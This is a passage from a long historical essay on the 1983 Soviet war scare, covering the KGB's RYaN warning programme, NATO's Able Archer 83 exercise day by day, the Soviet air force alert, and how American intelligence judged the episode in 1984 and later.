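Gordievsky called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". By his account, Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming signs even if they were sceptical, then became alarmed by the reports and demanded more. An officer who saw lights on late at the Ministry of Defence in London might think that somebody was finishing a budget, but he would report the lights because Moscow had asked about them, and leave out his explanation. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes the resulting conditions as "ripe for a false alarm".

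The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board accepted this account and wrote of a "self-reinforcing cycle". Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, instead called RYaN "window dressing" and said it amounted to regular reports that a given country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. But Bakatin took over only in 1991, so he may have seen reporting that continued after the fear behind it had faded. Gordievsky was working for the KGB in 1983, but he saw only one residency and had to infer how headquarters interpreted the reports it received.

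Headquarters may have known that its officers could be telling it what it wanted to hear. Under the procedures Shapkin brought to Berlin in 1984, field officers no longer received the list of indicators. Instead, they got tasks based on it, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language" in their replies.

### Three signs and one exercise

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how badly such reports could mislead. It is easiest to use with odds:

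*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the number of times likelier the evidence is if an attack is coming than if no attack is coming.

Suppose an analyst in Moscow starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that NATO is preparing to attack, which is odds of 1 to 999. Three reports then arrive, all of them matching entries in the KGB's catalogue. American transport aircraft are flying troops to Europe, soldiers have put on protective suits, and NATO has changed its military communications. Suppose also that each sign is 20 times likelier before an attack than in an ordinary week. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has found any that the KGB used.)

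| Reports received so far | Chance of attack if the signs are independent | Chance of attack if one exercise explains them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Airlift | 2% | 2% |
| Airlift and suits | 29% | 2% |
| Airlift, suits and communications | 89% | 2% |

The airlift raises the analyst's odds of an attack to 20 to 999 (about 2 per cent). Multiplying by 20 for the suits gives 400 to 999 (29 per cent), and multiplying by 20 again for the communications gives 8,000 to 999 (89 per cent).

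The analyst can multiply like this only if the signs are independent, so that in peacetime the presence of one doesn't make the others more likely. But an exercise makes all three likely at once, and Schaefer and colleagues match all three to NATO's manoeuvres in the autumn of 1983. Once troops have flown in for an exercise, they will wear suits and test communications whether or not anybody means to attack. These two signs therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the analyst should stay at 2 per cent. If he already knew that NATO held such exercises every autumn, even the airlift should barely have changed his estimate.

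A suspicious analyst would answer that an exercise is the perfect cover for an attack. The Soviet Union had used one that way before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. But a well-disguised attack looks the same from outside as a genuine exercise, so he could not use the three signs to tell them apart. His fear would have to rest on something else, such as his opinion of Ronald Reagan.

The KGB's 1984 catalogue is inconsistent about exercises. For a few indicators, such as unusual activity at NATO staffs, officers were to exclude anything connected with the alliance's large command exercises. Yet the KGB also listed troops held at readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". An officer could therefore treat an exercise as an innocent explanation or as a further sign of preparation for an attack. Fischer finds no evidence that either service ranked its indicators or gave them numerical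 weights, or that anyone had decided how many would justify a warning. The weights the Board described were part of the model of the balance of power.

Pressure to report makes the reports less reliable, even without an exercise. Suppose that a sign appears in 60 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 3 per cent of ordinary weeks, but an anxious officer also reports it half the time when it isn't there. Moscow will then receive a report in 80 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 51.5 per cent of ordinary weeks. The sign itself is 20 times likelier before an attack, but a report of it is only about 1.6 times likelier. Three such reports from separate officers would raise the chance of an attack from 0.1 per cent to only 0.4 per cent, but an analyst who assumed that every reported sign was real would put it at 89 per cent.

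### Still a research project

How much of this machinery existed in 1983? About a month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov discussed RYaN with Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence. According to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), he told the East Germans that "no central or principled decisions have been made yet". The KGB had ideas enough to fill seven binders, and a research institute was doing most of the work. It had not decided where to put the centre that would assess incoming reports. (The covering letter carries the date of 7 November, during the exercise, but the talks took place at the beginning of October.)

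Miles argues from records like this one that the planners saw RYaN above all as a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation" into using computers for intelligence analysis. Until early 1985 they regularly called it a "problem" to solve rather than an operation to carry out. In February 1983 the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, told Mielke that the work was "definitely not finalized". The KGB created a dedicated RYaN division only in July 1984. It set aside 300 posts for the programme, 50 of them in the new division, and planned to use about 15 of those to keep two people on duty around the clock. The Stasi began systematic collection in February 1985.

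Some of the people involved thought little of RYaN. Wolf called it a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Gordievsky said more than once that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, observed in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. Shapkin, a KGB general, warned the East Germans from Soviet experience that computer projects could fail before anyone used them. Jones presents that warning as a snide comment by Wolf, but Wolf's note attributes it to Shapkin.

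Miles concludes that neither the intelligence services nor the politicians of the Warsaw Pact would have trusted such a system enough to launch a preemptive strike based on its output. His evidence on that narrow point is strong. The system was still unfinished in October 1983, so nobody could have acted on its output.

But in the same Stasi record, Kryuchkov added that some residencies, including Bonn, already had assignments and had to report on them every two weeks. The Board's list of what Washington knew by 1984 included orders to KGB and Czechoslovak residencies to gather information on American preparations for war. So the KGB was collecting signs of an attack before it had settled how to assess them. An unfinished computer system would not have led anyone to launch missiles, but Soviet officials could still read the cables from the residencies.

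Miles also relies heavily on East German files for the programme's status, since the KGB's archives have never been generally open. The Stasi joined late, so its files may make the Soviet effort look newer than it was. Still, the files are better evidence than Wolf's memoirs. In 1984 Wolf's service recorded its "full agreement" with the KGB's approach, and it later built a warning system that in some respects surpassed the Soviet one. By the time Wolf wrote his memoirs, most of his service's files had been destroyed, and he had good reason to dissociate himself from an embarrassing project.

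Fischer, whose 1997 monograph did much to spread Gordievsky's account, revised his view after reading the Stasi papers. He wrote that the stark tone of the KGB cables had "mesmerized" most commentators, himself more than anyone. He now thought the Soviets were nervous, "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

### What remains if Miles is right

RYaN continued after the tension that produced it had eased. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes a monthly report from April 1989. In the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), analysts correctly described that year's Able Archer as a staff exercise in moving from peace to war. No report from November 1983 has come to light, so nobody can tell whether the analysts were as calm then. Miles writes that the programme "had nothing to show for itself". It ended in late 1991, about a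 month before the Soviet Union did.

Although RYaN was unfinished, it is evidence of what worried the people who ordered it. Andropov presented the search for signs of a surprise attack to the KGB's senior managers in 1981, and the KGB was still adding staff three years later. That fits a leadership that thought an attack was possible and wanted to hear of it in time, but it does not show that they expected one in any particular week.

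The programme also shows how hard it would have been for NATO to reassure Moscow. The KGB and the Stasi both had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters and knew the alliance's alert procedures in detail. Those procedures existed to give NATO enough warning to defend itself against a Warsaw Pact attack. But according to Fischer, the two services declared that NATO could also use them to prepare an attack. When NATO's headquarters began to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, the KGB had officers looking for signs of war and no agreed way to tell a rehearsal from preparations for a real attack.

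## Able Archer 83, day by day

Able Archer was an annual exercise for the headquarters that would have run a war in Europe. In November 1983, staff at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, and at the commands beneath it spent five days practising the move from conventional to nuclear war. Gregory Pedlow, SHAPE's chief historian, prepared the best outline of the exercise, a six-page summary, in 2013, and Jones published it. Few details of individual messages survive because NATO did not keep that kind of material.

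### The airlift and the exercise

Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge, NATO's annual series of exercises across Europe. The largest of the 1983 series was Reforger, for which American transport aircraft flew 16,044 soldiers across the Atlantic in eight days of radio silence. Over the whole series, more than 19,000 American troops arrived on some 170 flights, and about 40,000 soldiers from five countries fought a mock land war.

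Those soldiers were not part of Able Archer, although many accounts say they were. In 2013, Jones listed the airlift first among the exercise's non-routine elements. But the airlift belonged to the wider series, and the US Army's report counted that year's Reforger as the fifteenth. Reforger also cost about 22 times as much as Able Archer, according to figures the Air Force gave Congress.

Reforger and Able Archer shared a scenario. Reforger's troops practised the conventional phase of an imaginary war, and Able Archer's staff officers simulated its escalation to nuclear weapons. Some American troop movements continued until 15 November, so a Soviet officer had reason to watch the whole series of exercises rather than just its final week. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who was second in command of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer.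 He said Moscow had considered Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous exercises.

### The script

In the exercise script, NATO was Blue and the Warsaw Pact was Orange. New leaders had taken over in Orange and resented Blue's gains in the Persian Gulf. Orange invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, attacked NATO on every front on 4 November, and was using chemical weapons everywhere by the end of 6 November. The staff read all this as background. Play began on 7 November, three days into the war, because the planners wanted to rehearse the nuclear decision.

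NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe could not use nuclear weapons on his own authority, so the officer playing him had to request permission. He requested political guidance on 7 November, and on the morning of 8 November he asked to strike a few fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Approval came that evening, and the simulated strike took place the next morning. Orange kept advancing, so late on 9 November he requested a second strike. He received approval the following afternoon and carried out the strike on the morning of 11 November, when the exercise ended on schedule.

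The first round took about a day from request to explosion, and the second about a day and a half. An alliance of many governments might go through such a process if it were losing a conventional war, but a surprise first strike would have had to skip nearly all of it.

### New features and familiar ones

A British intelligence report of March 1984, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes, listed several changes from earlier years:

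- NATO had substantially altered its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war.
- Headquarters sent more messages down to the commands below them.
- In previous years the imaginary forces had started at general alert. In 1983, messages before the exercise moved them notionally from normal readiness up through the alert stages.

The simulated climb through the alert stages could have worried an eavesdropper most, because a country preparing for war would climb through the same stages. But there is less evidence for the climb than there seems to be. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in almost the same words as the British report, so the Board probably took the point from that report. Pedlow treats everything before 7 November as written background and does not mention signals that a Soviet listening post could have picked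 up.

The new message formats mattered because Soviet units had long collected NATO's practice release messages. Geli Batenin, who served on the Soviet General Staff, said after the Cold War that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. A change of format could have shaken that confidence. Nobody has found a Soviet document showing that it did, and Miles cites Batenin to argue that it did not.

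According to American Air Force records, Strategic Air Command sent nine officers to advise on the use of B-52 bombers, which had a conventional role early in the script. Participants repeatedly called the bombers' sorties "strikes", a word that suggested nuclear attack. An after-action report called this an "obvious slip of the tongue" but raised concern about what such a remark might imply if outsiders heard it.

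*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) cites the Board's report that American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. In *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017), an exchange of letters in *Survival*, Jones added that crews had driven Pershing missiles into the woods around Ulm, Heilbronn and Schwäbisch Gmünd. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that neither account was dated. The Board had only been "told" about the aircraft, and the missile story came from a sergeant who had taken part in an unspecified exercise. The missiles would also have been the older Pershing 1A, which could not reach the Soviet Union.

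Barrass is right about the dates. But the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe later recalled that bases including Ramstein, in West Germany, were simulating the preparation of combat aircraft during Able Archer. Those simulations may be what the Board had heard about. If so, Able Archer was still a command-post exercise, but anyone watching from outside the bases would have seen ground crews at work.

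Much of the rest was routine. The exercise took place every year, and Warsaw Pact intelligence had correctly described the purpose of the 1980 exercise. The 1983 script contained less nuclear play than earlier ones, and the Supreme Commander had ordered a further cut in the simulated exchange before the exercise began. Staff moved to an alternate war headquarters in helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. Jones counts the move as non-routine, though Pedlow describes it only as something they practised.

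The East German defence minister told his party leader in September that the manoeuvres would go much as they had before. Miles also quotes an East German military overview as evidence that the East Germans knew the script in advance and understood that the nuclear escalation served the exercise's aims. The overview is weaker evidence than he suggests, because its title refers to Wintex-Cimex 83, a different exercise held in March, and he has to argue that it covers Able Archer too.

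### Who took part

The players were SHAPE, its subordinate headquarters and other war headquarters across Europe. Small cells of officers at the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in London answered on behalf of their governments, and the exercise's directing staff played NATO's political side. Even the Supreme Commander did not take part, and his deputy, Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, played his role.

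Ronald Reagan and Vice President George Bush did not take part in the exercise. Neither did Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, although some accounts say she did. Miles checked her engagement diary for 7 to 11 November and found that she spent two days in Bonn with the West German chancellor and had a series of meetings in London.

The reason for the leaders' absence is less certain. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said he had worried about alarming the Russians and had agreed with the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to leave some "very obvious missing players". Miles accepts this account. Weinberger did not remember the agreement, and Pedlow wrote that nobody had ever planned to involve national leaders.

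McFarlane misremembered at least one detail of the exercise, calling a rehearsal of this kind "very rare" when NATO held one every autumn. But Pentagon officials reviewing Wintex-Cimex that March had asked for more senior players in Washington, so the idea of using them was under discussion. Whatever the reason, a Soviet agent checking on the president that week would have found him following his normal routine.

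### Three sets of dates

Histories of the exercise give its dates as 2 to 11, 3 to 11 or 7 to 11 November. NATO and American Air Force records show that play ran from 7 to 11 November.

The British report said the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November. Barrass prefers those dates too, partly because the Soviet General Staff put some of its forces on higher alert on 2 November. According to the Board, the Soviets expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November, and the American intelligence chief also remembered it starting on 3 November. If the messages about alert stages went out before the exercise itself began, that would explain why people listening at the time thought it had started early.

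The days of the week matter here because a weekend and a public holiday helped hide Soviet air force activity.

| Date | NATO | Soviet Union and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 1 Nov | | Listening units of four Warsaw Pact countries concentrate on the exercise |
| Wed 2 Nov | Start date in the British report | By 8 p.m. German time, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany are on alert |
| Thu 3 Nov | Start date in the American intelligence chief's account | Soviet air units stop flying, by the same account |
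| Fri 4 Nov | In the script, Orange attacks. At 10 p.m. American eavesdroppers report the Soviet alert | Flight stand-down begins, according to the Board |
| Sat 5 Nov | The intelligence chief reads the report at Ramstein | KGB headquarters sends London a list of signs of war |
| Sun 6 Nov | In the script, Orange uses chemical weapons | |
| Mon 7 Nov | Play begins | Anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution |
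| Tue 8 Nov | Supreme Commander asks for nuclear weapons and gets approval | KGB sends a flash telegram on this day or the next, by Gordievsky's account |
| Wed 9 Nov | First imaginary nuclear attack | Alert ends, according to Miles |
| Thu 10 Nov | Approval for a second attack | Last day of the stand-down, according to the Board |
| Fri 11 Nov | Second attack, end of exercise | Alert over and training flights back to normal, according to the Board |

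Soviet commanders gave the first order five days before the exercise began, and the day before the earliest date they expected it to start. So they were acting on the expected date rather than on anything they had heard during the exercise. This timing is consistent with a routine precaution, but also with a belief that an exercise was the most likely cover for an attack.

### What the Soviet air force did

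Most of what outsiders know about the alert comes from two American documents. The first is the *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a memorandum that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief at Ramstein in 1983, wrote when he retired. It prompted the second, the Board's 1990 review, from which censors have removed many lines.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), an appendix to an official history, printed the memorandum. After courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original, the department deleted the appendix. The National Security Archive republished it in November 2025. Historians therefore have only a transcription. Perroots was writing five years after the events, but he gave the serial number of one intercept report and the times both reports went out, so he was probably not relying on memory alone.

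By the evening of 2 November, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert, with extra staff manning their command posts day and night. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots took this from a report that the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, issued two days after the order. It is the best-documented of the Soviet measures. The often-repeated figure of 108 aircraft is less certain, because nobody counted them. Perroots calculated that there would have been at least that many if the order applied equally to every regiment.

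A request from a squadron at Neuruppin, north-west of Berlin, suggests that the weapons were real. The squadron asked permission to leave off its radar-jamming pods because its aircraft had an unexpected weight and balance problem. Crews would have known how a familiar load behaved, so Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before. The inference is plausible, but it does not establish that the weapons were nuclear.

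All units of the 4th Air Army, stationed in Poland, went on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, head of the Soviet air force, gave the order. Perroots was quoting a second National Security Agency report, dated 2 December, from a source too sensitive for quick distribution. This sourcing makes the report good evidence that some such order existed, but outsiders have not seen the intercept and cannot tell whether "preparations" meant checking codes and manning storage sites or fixing warheads to aircraft.

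According to the Board, Soviet air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The Board guessed that this was to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Perroots also described a secret stand-down, but said it began a day earlier.

Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, significantly more than in earlier years. The Board thought the Soviets were checking whether American warships were moving forward. This is probably the most reliable number on the list, because Western radar could follow aircraft over open water. The flights are also the least threatening item, since a government unsure what NATO was doing would want to look.

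The Board listed the transport of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. This would be the most alarming measure on the list, but the public evidence for it is the weakest. Censors have deleted the lines just before this item, so readers cannot tell whether the Americans saw the flights, overheard an order or heard about them from an agent. Perroots did not mention helicopters.

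The Board added that about a third of Soviet air force units took similar measures, but the rest of that sentence is missing too. Russian testimony confirms a limited alert. Soviet officials told interviewers after the Cold War that individual military districts had taken "certain steps". Akhromeyev denied that there had been a general alert.

Pedlow interviewed several senior SHAPE participants in 2006, and none recalled any unusual Soviet reaction. Terry said flatly that no scare had arisen. They can't have known much about the alert, because only a few people had received the reports of it.

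### Ordinary explanations

The Soviet Union celebrated the anniversary of its revolution on 7 November, which gave its forces a reason besides Able Archer to be on guard. An officer in the missile forces recalled that some launch sites raised their readiness and ran drills during the exercise. His superiors told the crews that the holiday increased the danger of attack, and did not mention NATO. The holiday and the weekend just before it could also explain why the Soviet air force did not fly on those days. They do not explain why flying stopped before the weekend and stayed suspended until 10 November, or why the 4th Air Army prepared to use nuclear weapons.

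Soviet forces also routinely responded to NATO exercises, as NATO did to Soviet ones. According to the Board, Soviet forces had watched Able Archer more closely than usual in other years and raised readiness at selected garrisons. Miles interprets the 1983 alert as another such response, a reminder to Washington that the Soviet Union could respond to any provocation.

The secrecy is hard to reconcile with that reading, because a show of strength works only if the other side sees it. The Board noted that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps to be taken covertly, and American intelligence missed the stand-down for nearly a week. A commander who was taking precautions against an attack and feared provoking NATO would have had good reason to hide them. The Board also called the response "unparalleled in scale" and said it included some activity that the Americans had previously seen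 only in crises.

By Miles's account, the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script turned nuclear. This timing is his best argument, because nobody who feared that the exercise would become a real attack would have relaxed then.

The date is doubtful, though. Miles relies on an article by Barrass, a 2007 interview with a Soviet missile general and a later article by Fischer. The Board, which had access to American intercepts, wrote that the alert was evidently over by 11 November and that training flights in East Germany returned to normal that day. Some units may have stood down before others, which would reconcile the accounts. But if most of the aircraft stayed armed until 11 November, the alert ended only when the exercise did, and Miles's argument fails.

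The Soviet air force seems to have taken more serious precautions against this exercise than it had in other years, involving some of its nuclear units. An air marshal could have ordered them even if the Politburo did not expect an attack.

### Perroots's decision

Perroots recalled no unusual tension in Europe in early November, although American troops had just invaded Grenada and a bomb had killed American marines in Beirut. The one thing he found strange was that Soviet listening units had not gone home after the main autumn manoeuvres.

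On the morning of Saturday 5 November he read the report on the fighter-bombers in East Germany. The order was by then two and a half days old. He discussed the report with his air analysts, then went to General Billy Minter, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, and told him there was unusual activity across the border, probably in reaction to Able Archer.

Minter asked whether they should increase "the real force generation", the air force term for arming aircraft, crewing them and making them ready to fly. American bases were already simulating this as part of the exercise. According to a CIA reply to Perroots's memorandum, Minter had the authority to order the real increase himself.

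Perroots advised against it, saying they would watch the situation carefully but there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture". Minter left his forces as they were.

Nothing changed the general's mind over the next few days. The weekend, and then the holiday, offered an easy explanation for the absence of flying. On about 9 November, overhead photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air defence alert at one East German base, and the Americans finally raised a warning condition. By then the stand-down had lasted a week, according to Perroots.

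He learned about the 4th Air Army only from the report of 2 December, three weeks after the exercise. His intelligence centre in West Germany had not been on the electronic distribution list for material that sensitive, an omission he later corrected. He wrote that the two reports together gave "a much more ominous picture", and that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known this in November.

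The CIA reply disputed one of Perroots's points, his complaint that the American warning system had never registered the alert. The CIA's reviewers wrote that the Defense Department's indicators had shown Soviet air units in Poland and East Germany at a high state of alert, but no other Soviet strategic forces, and that he had advised restraint anyway. If they were right, he showed more judgment than he gave himself credit for. But his own account of the late report fits better with that of the Board, which also found that the alert had raised no alarm in the warning system and that its extent became known only weeks later.

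For six months afterwards, Perroots lectured colleagues about the episode. He suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, because holding it then "causes a warning problem that can never be solved".

### If Minter had armed his aircraft

In 1989 Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun "a precautionary generation of forces" instead of waiting for more information. He did not work it out, but the documents support a rough answer.

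If Minter had ordered real weapons loaded onto aircraft on 5 November, his bases would have been making real preparations for war while also simulating them. Until then, a Soviet analyst could attribute the radio traffic, gas masks and taxiing aircraft to the exercise, but the exercise would not have explained live weapons on the wings.

Soviet observers were watching for an alert during a NATO exercise. When the Warsaw Pact rehearsed its defence against a surprise attack, NATO always attacked out of a large training manoeuvre, before it had reached full readiness. On 5 November the KGB told its London officers that an attack might follow within seven to ten days of a preliminary decision, and asked them to watch for alerts at bases. Gordievsky remembered the flash telegram of 8 or 9 November as reporting an alert at American bases. There was no such alert, and the text of the telegram has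 never surfaced. If Minter had ordered an alert, however, such a report would have been accurate.

The Soviet air force had armed one squadron in each regiment, and if American forces had gone on alert, its obvious next step would have been to arm the others. American eavesdroppers would have picked up some of that, and Minter's staff would have taken it as proof that their worry was justified. Each side would then have been reacting to the other's reaction and could honestly have called its own measures defensive. According to the CIA reply's summary, Perroots worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

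Even so, several steps would have remained between two alerts and a war. Minter could arm aircraft but could not release nuclear weapons. Soviet pilots also needed an order from the top, and aircraft can stand armed for days without taking off. The Board thought disaster would also have required something such as "a series of ill-timed coincidences" or faulty intelligence. Perroots was unsure how close to war the two sides came, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

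The Board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed", which is fair given the information he had. Either choice was risky. If the Soviet squadrons had been loading weapons for an attack, they would have caught most of Minter's aircraft unarmed. Weinberger recalled having the same worry about a North Korean exercise that everybody knew was an annual event. He had kept asking, "What if it isn't? We've lost about five days of time."

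## How American intelligence judged the scare in 1984 and 1990

Leonard Perroots had a few hours to decide what the Soviet alert meant. Analysts in Washington studied the same question for six months and concluded that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent war. In 1990 a presidential board reviewed the same files and some newer ones, and concluded that at least some of those leaders had feared one.

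At first hardly anyone in Washington asked whether the Soviets had feared an attack. None of the President's Daily Briefs that autumn mentioned the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. On 14 November 1983, three days after the exercise ended, the Pentagon and the CIA completed a joint comparison of the two countries' nuclear forces. In a passage Jones quotes, they admitted that "we do not know what would convince them that a US strike was imminent". They added that American analysts had implicitly assumed that the Soviets assessed the balance much as the Americans did.

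In December, CIA analysts concluded that Moscow did not expect a military confrontation soon and was exaggerating the danger to stop the missiles and divide the alliance. They thought Moscow's real worry was the military balance in five or ten years.

### A warning from London

In March 1984 British intelligence sent Washington a report on the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. Its source, Oleg Gordievsky, was still working for the KGB in London. Some American officials took the report seriously. That month the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for all the agencies, wrote a memorandum on the subject. Though heavily censored, it shows that some officials already thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises.

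Most American officials did not share the British concern, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The British ambassador, Sir Oliver Wright, took the matter to Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. Wright was unclear about the details, and the aide who knew them best was abroad. An officer from the department's intelligence bureau then gave Eagleburger a sceptical version of events, which the officer later said was designed to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office was using the story to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles.

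Britain was an odd target for that suspicion, because its officials had feared in 1979 that arms control would become an excuse not to deploy, and it had since agreed to host cruise missiles. But some officials in Britain's Ministry of Defence distrusted the report too.

### The estimate of May 1984

The British concern led American intelligence agencies to issue a formal review on 18 May 1984. It was a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment on an urgent question, and its main author was Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. By then he had to explain several events besides Able Archer: the Soviet navy had held a major exercise in the Norwegian Sea and sent large numbers of missile submarines out of port, Soviet crews had fired SS-20 missiles at an unprecedented rate, and Moscow was trying to change the rules for flights to West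 Berlin.

Ermarth and his colleagues believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They wrote that a military or political purpose was enough to explain each Soviet action. They called the response to Able Archer a "counterexercise", though "somewhat greater than usual". They thought the KGB's secret orders to look for signs of attack simply reflected the spread of Soviet propaganda through the security services.

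They based their judgment of November mainly on the small size of the alert. By "confining heightened readiness to selected air units", they wrote, Moscow had "clearly revealed" that it saw no possibility of a NATO attack at that time. A government expecting nuclear war would surely ready its missiles, submarines and armies as well, and the agencies had seen no such preparations. Ermarth still defended this reasoning decades later, saying that the CIA knew enough about how Soviet forces would prepare for war to "judge confidently the difference" between real preparations and noise. War on the Rocks (2021) agrees with him and argues that an alert during a large NATO exercise does not by itself prove a close call.

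The argument works only if frightened Soviet leaders would have ordered a wider alert and the Americans would have noticed it. Both assumptions are doubtful. The estimate stressed the absence of a force-wide alert, but the Board pointed out that American intelligence had not seen one since the Second World War, even during the Cuban missile crisis. Ermarth's team had also not specified what a defensive precaution would look like. Some intelligence officials later told the Board that the Soviets might have been improving their readiness just enough to meet an attack without provoking one, in which case the Americans would have seen only a limited alert.

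The Americans might also have missed part of the alert. When analysts had no information about a Soviet unit, they apparently assumed that it had not raised its readiness. Perroots wrote that claiming they would have detected a real alert "may be whistling through the graveyard", because Western collectors had been working to a peacetime routine. One Soviet missile officer later recalled that some launch sites had raised their readiness. This suggests that the alert may have gone beyond the air force, although his superiors gave the holiday as the reason.

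The alert's limited scale is still evidence that Moscow did not think war likely that week. But the analysts had written that Moscow saw no *possibility* of an attack. If that were so, the Soviet air force would have had little reason to keep armed aircraft at 30 minutes' notice, except for show.

The analysts began their conclusion with "We are confident", even though they admitted that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' outlook, were unsure how the Politburo made decisions, and had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets had interpreted recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text, they also allowed that the propaganda might "conceivably" reflect a real worry about an attack in the near future.

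Jones also says the 1984 estimate contains a factual error. The estimate stated that in private diplomatic exchanges over the previous six months the Soviets had not "betrayed any fear of a US attack". Jones counters with Andropov's warning to Averell Harriman that Washington might be nearing a dangerous "red line". But Andropov met Harriman in June 1983, eleven months before the estimate, so the warning does not contradict it.

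Ten days after the estimate, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, Hugh Montgomery, sent Secretary of State George Shultz a version for Britain and the other NATO governments. His covering note recalled that British concerns had prompted the review, which began with Able Archer. Yet someone had removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet response from the allies' version. A wish to protect intercepts could explain cutting the details of the Soviet alert, but it would hardly explain cutting the name of an exercise in which the allies had taken part. Any ally that relied on this version would have had no reason to run the next Able Archer differently. Jones thinks the omission may also be one reason why senior officers at NATO's headquarters remembered no war scare.

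### Cheap talk and costly trucks

The CIA's director, William Casey, was less sure than his analysts. On 19 June 1984 he sent Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff, who watched for signs of war. They had looked further back than the May estimate did, and they listed "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest and had delayed troop rotations. Factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks.

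Casey argued that these measures lent the Soviet expressions of fear "a dimension of genuineness" that intelligence reports often missed. Bluster should do little harm to the country doing it, but these measures hurt the Soviet economy and annoyed Soviet soldiers.

This is a good argument against pure propaganda, but it does not establish fear. A state preparing to attack would bear the same costs, and Casey himself described the pattern as one of "increasing aggressiveness". According to the Board, the army had last withheld its help with the harvest before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the Soviet Union was the one attacking. (CIA reviewers wrote in 1989 that it had happened only once since 1945, in 1984, so even the precedent is uncertain.)

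Reagan called the events "really scary". Ermarth and a colleague had meanwhile prepared talking points for Casey within a day. Casey was to say that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger and that the May estimate was still the CIA's best judgment.

The agencies repeated that judgment in August in almost the same words. They acknowledged that the Soviets had done some unprecedented things in the previous six months but found ordinary reasons for nearly all of them. At least one of these explanations did not hold up. The agencies attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after it ended. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the draft too categorical. The procedure did not allow him to comment in the estimate itself, so he sent its drafter a memorandum.

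### Five years of different answers

Gordievsky defected in July 1985, and that October a report based on his debriefing and his KGB documents began to circulate among a few American officials. Over the next three years, the intelligence agencies gave several different assessments of the scare.

| Date | What American analysts concluded |
|---|---|
| May and August 1984 | Soviet leaders see no genuine danger of imminent conflict |
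| July 1985 | The KGB's orders probably answered real concern among leaders, and Moscow had not meant them to leak |
| 1986 | The CIA does not know how far the scare "represented a real fear of imminent nuclear war" |
| December 1987 | Top leaders "on the whole" did not think a surprise attack in peacetime a serious prospect |
| February 1988 | "High-level political concern" lay behind the KGB's search for signs of attack |
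| December 1988 | Soviet leaders had not taken some precautions that real fear should have produced |

The July 1985 conclusion was the strongest argument against the propaganda theory. Some officials had argued that Moscow wanted its secret orders to reach Western intelligence as part of the propaganda. The analysts strongly doubted this, because Moscow could not control when such a leak would happen or what it would contain. They also judged that the orders were probably a response to real concerns among Soviet leaders, which counted against Ermarth's version, in which the bureaucracy had merely echoed the propaganda. In February 1988 the agencies dropped the "probably" and traced the KGB's search to the political leadership.

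Few people read that conclusion. An American assessment of Soviet intelligence would have interested the KGB, so the agencies put it in an annex to an estimate that already had a very small readership. In December 1988 they repeated the older doubts in an estimate for a wider audience.

### Perroots reopens the case

By then Perroots was head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. When he retired in January 1989, he sent his memorandum about Able Archer to the director of the CIA and to the Board, a panel of outside advisers to the president.

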